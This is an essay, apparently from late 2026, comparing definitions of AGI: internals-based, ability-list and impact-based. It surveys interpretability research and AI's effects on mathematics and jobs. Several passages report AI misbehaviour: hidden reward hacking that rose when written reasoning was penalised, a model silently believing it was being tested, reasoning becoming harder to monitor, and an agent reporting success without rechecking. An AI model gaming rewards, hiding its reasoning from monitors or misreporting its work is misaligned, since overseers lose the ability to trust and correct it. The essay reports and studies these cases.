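Two people could agree completely about what a network does and still disagree about whether it understands. For example, the taxi network trained on random walks handled nearly all detours, but its routes implied an impossible street map, so people who accept every measurement of it could still disagree about whether it understands Manhattan.

A definition would have to specify how accurate a causal model must be, how many subjects it must cover and how consistently the system must use it. These requirements can conflict. One system might have good causal models of 60 subjects out of 100 and always use them, while another has good models of 90 but uses them only half the time, relying otherwise on memorised fragments. The second covers more subjects, but it answers from a causal model in only 45% of cases, against 60% for the first. Which one understands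 the world better depends on how the definition weighs coverage against consistency, and no experiment can determine that.

Other fields also have to set thresholds. A driving examiner who allows a few minor mistakes has chosen an arbitrary number, but she can defend it by checking whether people who pass have fewer accidents. The natural equivalent for understanding is to check how well a system copes with new situations, but that is a measure of behaviour. An internal measurement might predict that behaviour very well, but the definition would then be based on behaviour, with the internal measurement as a proxy. People who think understanding matters even when it makes no difference to behaviour have no comparable way to check a threshold.

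Better standards for interpretability research (the study of how networks work inside) would not supply the threshold. Barez and colleagues criticize researchers for using incompatible measures, and they propose judging explanations on five qualities, including completeness, stability and causal validity. An explanation could score perfectly on all five even if the system it describes is only a collection of crude tricks.

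### From understanding to understanding as people do

A requirement that AI understand things "like we do" needs a description of how people understand them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out that in people "an enormous amount of processing takes place without our knowledge". Brains are also in some ways harder to study than networks. Researchers can copy a network, run it twice on the same input and change a single activation the second time, but they can't do this with a person.

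It is also unclear how closely a model's processing must resemble a person's. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same internal "addition module" to add 7 and 9 and to work out what day comes two days after Friday. A child who counts on her fingers for both problems also reuses one method, so at that level the model seems quite humanlike. But her brain may represent numbers quite differently, and a definition would have to specify whether that matters.

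A very demanding standard would also exclude people. Many adults who can ride a bicycle can't draw one that would work, and people plan by rules of thumb too. A fair comparison would measure people's shortcuts and inconsistencies with the same tests, but most studies of networks have no human group.

### What models write about their reasoning

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it computed, so asking the model can't replace the much harder work of tracing its internals. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Their tracing had instead shown that it combined an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit.

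The model was not necessarily lying. Its training data contained many written explanations of addition, while its own method developed because it produced the right answers, and nothing in training required the method to match the explanations.

Reasoning that a model writes *before* it answers is better evidence, since the model can use what it has written. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed the notes it kept while playing the ARC games to remember its plans. But training can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does.

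Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

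If the 26% increase roughly matches the growth in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

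Any definition of AGI that relies on written reasoning has a serious problem, because it would give companies a motive to train models to write reasoning that looks causal, careful and humanlike. Google's result suggests that such training can change the writing without improving the behaviour to match.

Models may also need to write out less of their reasoning as they become more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

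### Who can examine the weights

Anyone with an account can test a leading model, but normally only its developer can examine its weights and activations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models, so most outside researchers study open models such as Llama and Qwen. Their findings may not apply to the closed ones, because two models can do the same task in different ways.

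For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a new method that a team at Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The team published the training code and trained versions of the tool for open models, so outsiders can check the method but can't repeat the examination of Opus.

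An internals-based criterion would therefore leave a company largely to judge its own claim to have built AGI, and AI Snake Oil notes that companies have "enormous incentives" to make that claim. A company could let independent examiners inspect its system, which would help with the first two steps of the argument, but the examiners would still have no agreed threshold for understanding.

### What interpretability research achieved in 2026

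Optimists can reply that people dismissed internals too early, and results from 2026 give them considerable support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

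In Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so in principle the two models could develop a private code. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods.

Gurnee and colleagues used a different method, the "Jacobian lens", which estimates how activations partway through a model tend to affect its final layer, averaged over a large body of ordinary text, and converts the result into words. This shows researchers which concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The team found a relatively small set of representations that the model can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*,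 says many readers took this as a claim that Claude is conscious, when Gurnee and colleagues' paper only draws an analogy with one theory of conscious thought.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), a paper by other researchers, applies the lens to a model's written reasoning to check whether the text matches the computation behind it. That partly answers the worry about unreliable explanations, but the lens detects only what a model is close to saying. It leaves out automatic processing, which might include the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

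These tools mostly improve the first step, from activations to a representation that the model uses. Goodfire's addition module also helps with the second step, because an explanation that covers numbers, weekdays and months can be tested on more cases than one that covers only sums. None of this work establishes how much understanding is enough or how humanlike it must be. Better tools can help with those questions, but people still have to decide what "understanding" should mean.

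Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully understanding how its models work. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted towards safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding its cause. This work requires knowing what a particular model was doing in a particular incident, but not whether the model understands the world as people do.

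## Definitions that list human mental abilities instead

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for over a century without agreeing on how the brain produces it. They give people many short tests, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as a measure of one ability. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to this work. Two recent proposals do use research into human thinking to define AGI by a list of mental abilities. They test each ability separately, which doesn't require knowing how a system works inside.

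### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most clinical intelligence tests. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as short-term memory, and those into narrower ones.

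Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Describe what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
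| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
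| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4%), deduction (2%), working out what other people believe (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation, or inferring an unstated rule from feedback (1%). GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and these scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original table. At least one of GPT-5's zeros is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra can work out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But when the AGI Society compared Astra with the proposed tests of general intelligence, it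 found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some dimensions.

### A zero in long-term memory

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. One alternative is to require a minimum score on every ability, such as 50%. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | At least 50% on every ability? |
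| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on nine abilities, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% | No |
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | No |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | No |

The average puts the first system far ahead of the second, while the other two rules put it behind. Raising GPT-5's memory storage to 30% would add three points to its average and 54 to its geometric mean. GPT-5 would still fail the minimum rule, because four of its other abilities are also below 50%.

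*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues against the plain average and combines a range of formulas, from the average to much stricter ones. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure. The result depends partly on a technical choice. Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth of full marks, because a single zero would otherwise reduce the stricter formulas to zero. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, whereas replacing its zero with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than the average to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores at the time (10% to 18%). This is weak support, since percentages on two different scales can easily be close by chance.

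Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total, because a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, which they describe as a form of "amnesia". Their definition is also stricter than the averaging suggests, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks on all ten abilities.

The choice of rule matters more for claims about being *close* to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass that threshold with barely half marks for long-term memory, yet the same article describes a system as arguably only as strong as its weakest link.

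### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, proposes another list, of ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

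Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

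Burnell and colleagues do not combine the scores into a total. A system that outperformed 99% of people on nine faculties but nobody on memory would have a severe weakness in memory, and they would conclude that it could not match the generality of human intelligence.

Outperforming the median person on all ten faculties is a demanding standard that most people would fail. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would meet it. The real share would be larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

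The framework has no results yet, and the paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. The paper also reports large gaps in existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to develop the missing evaluations.

### When a workaround counts as an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a language model might seem to remember a long project because its input contains the whole history. But one of their own tests of memory storage requires a model to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier the same day. A model could pass by rereading the conversation or looking up the address in saved notes.

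"A Definition of AGI" argues that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working well when a task takes days or weeks. That is a good reason to make the tests longer. The paper also says that looking up facts in a database can't replace "holistic, integrated memory". But if a system with saved notes passed even the longer tests, this objection would be only about how its memory worked, and the definition would again depend on the system's internals.

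Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. But they would not, for example, credit a system with remembering the answer to a history question if it found the answer by searching the internet. They suggest settling such cases test by test and giving the human participants the same tools. They also write that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, although answers alone don't always show which one a system used.

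### Human abilities and machine abilities

Psychologists identified the CHC abilities from differences in people's test scores. If everyone had the same capacity for memory, scores on memory tests would vary only by luck, and people who did well on one test would be no more likely to do well on another. Memory would not show up as a separate ability, even though everyone was using it. The theory describes how people vary, and a machine's abilities may not divide up in the same way.

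Language may be separate from reasoning in people but not in language models. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to use language but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. In language models, however, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sees no clear separation between language and reasoning, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

A test may also measure a different ability in a machine than in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, measures reasoning in people who can see the patterns easily. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text. A low score on the visual version would have understated their reasoning ability.

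Hendrycks and colleagues justify using human abilities on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues treat their list as a starting point, accepting that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. These are reasonable arguments for using such a list to check whether a system can do what people can do. They do not justify treating the items as the machine's components, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they compare the ten abilities to parts of an engine and call several of them "highly defective".

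### Better scores without better abilities

A short test works for people because its questions sample a much wider ability. Someone who can remember eight digits can usually remember a short shopping list too. But a developer could train a model to do very well on digit lists without improving its memory for anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues respond that evaluators should rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They define the tasks in general terms, not as a fixed set of questions, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues call for private tests in varied formats, with independent checks. These precautions make it much harder to succeed by memorising answers, but they help less if a developer trains a model on huge numbers of similar tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its puzzles.

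The weights are also open to dispute. CHC theory doesn't supply them, and if abilities are weighted equally, how much each counts depends on how they are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a CHC list in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to favour breadth. DeepMind's framework has no weights for its ten faculties, but researchers would still have to decide how to combine the tasks within each one.

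### Agreeing on a result

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves, and they accept that the totals may differ. Their definition is only partly operational because competent graders might disagree.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes DAF-AGI, a way to judge definitions. It rates each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the results, whether outsiders can verify them, and who may revise the definition.

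The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, and not under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Levels of AGI" or Chollet's approach. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. It sounds stronger than it is because the "well-educated adult" comes from a definition that requires *all* the listed abilities, while the claim requires success on only *many* tasks.

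DAF-AGI has not passed a similar test. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so nobody knows yet whether two people using the framework would reach the same verdict. The paper calls for others to apply it independently.

### Writing out the world model

Upreti and colleagues use a list of abilities for a narrower purpose, to find out why AI agents fail at long tasks. Their measure of "cognitive depth" has five criteria:

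- responding to changes in context that matter and ignoring those that don't
- keeping track of earlier events and commitments
- combining information from different sources and tools
- changing strategy after feedback
- monitoring its own progress

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, based on the agent's behaviour over the whole task.

In one example, a coding agent fixes a faulty "<" sign in a program, runs a test and gets a different error. Its next edit accidentally restores the faulty sign, and it then reports success without running the test again. An ordinary benchmark would record one failure, but the criteria distinguish three: the agent forgot its first edit, didn't notice that the error had changed, and chose to stop without checking.

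Upreti and colleagues also recommend that developers have agents write out their world model where people can inspect it. The written model would include what each tool does and when it works, what the agent can and can't do, and a diagram of causes and effects. This design recommendation is separate from the five criteria. They predict that agents with written models will score higher on the criteria than agents without them, even if both complete the same number of tasks, but they leave a benchmark to test this for future work. They make no claim about general intelligence.

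A written causal diagram is much easier to check than a network's activations. But as with Astra's notes on the ARC games, researchers would have to edit the diagram to find out whether the agent uses it.

### The place of causes, planning and learning

Both lists include some causal understanding, planning and learning, but not in the proportions that an internals-based definition would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues give storing new memories 10% of the total score and planning only 1%, so a system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%. Causal understanding has no entry of its own, but part of it falls under common sense, which gets 2%, and part under a visual task that involves judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. DeepMind makes learning a separate faculty and includes planning in another, but lists causal knowledge under memory, as one of several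 kinds of common sense.

Neither list requires a system to do these things "like we do". Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 would score the same in arithmetic as the method children learn at school. Ignoring the method loses little if understanding means being able to use knowledge in new situations and the tests are varied enough. But for people who want AGI to think as humans do, the lists leave out the most important part of the definition.

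## The argument for setting internals aside when studying impacts

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a few short paragraphs of their May 2025 essay why they set aside definitions based on internals. Their argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The aim is to understand AI's effects on the world.
2. Researchers can't reliably observe a system's internals.
3. Developers can build systems that pass behavioural tests of humanlike qualities without having those qualities.
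4. AI abilities are jagged, so AI will probably have transformative effects long before any system is humanlike in every respect.
5. So nobody can apply an internals-based definition, and even if someone could, it would not mark the moment that matters to people who study impacts.

The claim that nobody can apply a definition based on internal understanding assumes both that a network's internals are hard to observe and that behavioural tests are unreliable. Researchers could apply the definition if they could either identify understanding from a network's activations or infer it from a reliable behavioural test. The Turing test isn't reliable enough for this, since GPT-4.5 passed it partly by writing short, casual replies.

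The claim that a definition based on internals picks out the wrong moment depends on the aim of studying impacts and on jaggedness. Even if a new tool could establish without error whether a system understands causes as people do, someone who wanted to know when AI will change office work would still get the date of a different event. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore drop everything they say about observing and testing internals and still have a reason to set internals aside. But they would need the aim of studying impacts, because the timing of economic effects doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what a mind is.

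An interest in impacts is not enough by itself to justify setting internals aside. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are not interested in internals "for their own sake", but internals could still be worth measuring if they predict impacts, just as a doctor who cares only about whether her patients survive still takes their blood pressure. Jaggedness counts against using internals to predict impacts, but mainly if the standard is a system that is humanlike "on all dimensions". A definition that required a single quality, such as lasting learning, might predict AI's effects better.

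The premises are also in some tension. If nobody can observe internals, then the claim that a system was not yet humanlike when its effects arrived has to be inferred from the system's failures. Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they say that AI lacks "a toddler's understanding of the world" in some ways. The inference is reasonable, since failing at a simple task is usually better evidence that a quality is missing than succeeding is evidence that it is present. But failures can mislead too. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion in the ARC-AGI-3 games came from a harness that deleted its earlier reasoning.

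The timing is a bigger problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's economic effects will take decades. Suppose AI capable of reorganising most office work arrives in 2027, employers take 25 years to adopt it, and a fully humanlike system arrives in 2040. Most of the effects would then come after the humanlike system, even if abilities had been jagged until 2040. Jaggedness implies only that systems capable of large effects come before humanlike ones. This doesn't support the internals-based definition, because 2040 would be the wrong date for both the useful technology and its effects. The weaker claim that these dates can be far apart is enough for the argument.

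### The case against the other two kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend an impact-based or behaviour-based definition instead. They think that all three kinds have a "fatal flaw".

Impact-based definitions come closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor care about, but these definitions describe the state of the world more than they describe an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. The answer becomes clear only after businesses have adopted the system widely, which is too late to serve as a warning. People can apply behaviour-based definitions much earlier, but developers then work on raising the benchmark score, and the resulting systems may not be useful.

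They conclude that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project could treat as a goal because an explosion is impossible to miss and the weapon had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediately consequential, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

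This conclusion depends on a view they set out at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. These took decades to change the economy because people had to develop products, train workers, reorganise companies and write new laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

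Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power to change its surroundings. For example, a model may be capable of writing a perfect order for laboratory chemicals, but it gains the power to buy them when someone connects it to the company's purchasing account. People decide how much power to grant, so we can't predict a system's impact from a test of its capability.

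### Earlier reasons for leaving internals out

Other researchers had left internals out of their definitions before 2025, for different reasons. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) needed a question that experts who disagreed about AI would all be willing to answer. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups, including participants in AGI conferences and in a philosophy conference where many doubted that AI would progress easily. They received 170 responses to 549 invitations.

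They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because respondents would associate the term with a particular camp, and "human-level intelligence" because it tended to provoke resistance. Instead, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human".

This let people with very different ideas about how such a machine would work answer the same question. Among the AGI conference participants, 46% thought that whole brain simulation might be one of the most useful approaches, while none of the respondents from a list of highly cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they predicted.

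One expert still objected to the wording because he or she could not say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether they meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. Suppose a country has 100 professions and ten of them employ 60% of its workers. A machine that could do only those ten would qualify only on the second reading.

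In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the priorities of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply, so he set aside questions such as whether it would have humanlike consciousness or emotions. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

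Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then becomes the main cause of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or accounted for more than half of the world's wages.
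- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

plex, Yaakov T and Worley, in *Transformative AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explain that the term refers to AI's effects, while "AGI" refers to its capabilities. That fits Karnofsky's rough definition better than the detailed one, which partly concerns what systems *could* do. A system could meet the condition about jobs before anyone had lost one.

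As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to others, so a system that once outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work" might no longer do so, even if it got no worse. Fixing the list of jobs in 2016 solves this problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor's other objections still apply. People can apply the rough definition only in hindsight, and the detailed one assumes that they can tell in advance what a system could do in a real economy.

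Karnofsky anticipated their point about jaggedness. He thought AI might transform the world by surpassing people in a few important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. This mattered for his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because such a change is more likely if it can happen in many ways, some of which don't require most functions of a human brain.

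Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, were concerned that terms like AGI make policymakers and forecasters consider too few possible futures. They define transformative AI by its potential to cause "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. They distinguish three levels:

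| Level | Extent of the change | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Mostly one area of society | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Large enough to change measures of human progress sharply | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

In their view, surveillance and drone technology that already existed might cause narrowly transformative change if enough governments used it. They also suggest that many separate AI services could together replace most jobs. No single system would then need a humanlike mind, and a definition of AGI based on internals might never apply to anything, even if AI had an enormous effect on society.

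Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also give a reason to doubt that AI's effects will take decades. AI works with information technology that people already have, so it might spread much faster than electricity did. Employers would still have to reorganise their work, but the history of electricity is only a rough guide to how long that would take.

### "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues argue that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. In their view, what a machine can do is much easier to measure and matters more for its impacts. They also point out that language models have succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't strictly require brainlike processes.

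"Levels of AGI" rates how well a system performs and whether it does so on one kind of task or many. Above the lowest level, it compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
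| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks or what share is enough, and they leave developing a benchmark to others. The ratings are therefore approximate, and the ones for 2023 are of little use for judging current systems.

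They define AGI by what a system could do, so one able to do people's jobs would qualify even if the law prevented it from doing them. Whether a system is AGI would then not depend on society's decisions, whereas under OpenAI's charter it does. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can establish this potential in advance, because no simulation reproduces the complexity of real work convincingly enough.

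Morris and colleagues give the image generator DALL-E 2 as an example of how much the setting can matter. They rate it as Expert because it produced better pictures than most people could draw. In practice it might have been only Competent, since most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best results.

They also treat autonomy separately from capability, because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power.

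Their exclusion of internals is less final than Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a footnote, they accept that interpretability research may lead to measures of a system's processes, and that future definitions might use them. Better tools would weaken their argument about ease of measurement, but not the argument that humanlike internals and large effects can arrive at very different times.

### Large effects in 2026

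Some evidence now bears on the prediction that AI will have large effects before it is fully humanlike. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak.

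In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. It also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and by the next day had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

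This was one of many such results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an earlier release. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

This large effect on mathematics does not depend on whether the model reasons as mathematicians do. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Anyone who wants to know whether the Kakeya conjecture is true can use the result without first determining what the model understands.

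There is also evidence that leading systems were still uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. The agents in that test predate the October results, so the comparison is not exact.

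Such gaps don't always last. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, and its successor mastered the games two months later. Large effects may therefore arrive only shortly before a fully humanlike system.

The October proofs have not transformed society either. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to understand them. The announcement also included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any program could solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on it. As 杨 explains, the disproof means faster programs may be possible, but people still have to find them and put them to use.

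Mathematics might already have undergone what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call narrowly transformative change, since a theorem stays proved once someone proves it. It will take longer to see whether the way mathematicians work has changed permanently.

Evidence from the job market covers many more people, but the cause is less clear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs.

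They suspect that AI is part of the explanation but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate also depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for other reasons, the whole gap would disappear. AI is also an unlikely cause of the first losses, in April 2023, because ChatGPT had been released only five months earlier. Few employers could have reorganised their work around it by then, especially if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that companies adopt technology slowly.

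Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This comparison helps rule out causes that affected all industries equally, but the industries that use the most AI may also have hired unusually many people during the pandemic. In the subtitle of its report, the Burning Glass Institute says that AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is more definite than these figures alone justify.

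Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the effect would be far below Karnofsky's threshold, which concerns the tasks in most of the world's jobs. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that AI can greatly change a field before becoming fully humanlike, but it doesn't yet establish that AI will transform society as a whole before then.

### Replacing AGI with more specific milestones

Toner also wants people to stop using AGI as a milestone, but mainly because the term no longer helps them understand one another. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term pointed in a clear enough direction. Now that systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, two people can discuss AGI without noticing that one means o3 with tools and the other means AI that could run civilisation without humans.

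Agreement on one definition would solve that problem but not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They doubt that people could predict what happens next from knowing that AI had reached any such threshold.

Toner recommends naming the particular development one expects to change things and explaining why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which might lead to very rapid progress, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She also lists AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive job losses, and conscious AI, which should change how people treat it. People have tried to include adaptability and consciousness in definitions of AGI. Toner treats them as separate milestones with their own consequences, so a person can care about one without deciding whether it amounts to AGI.

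She is also cautious about using economic statistics to recognise a transformation, because some of the people who have thought most about the question expect that enormous changes might not show up clearly in them. She prefers signs such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. As of November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani describe advanced AI as "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study these limits and how to change them.

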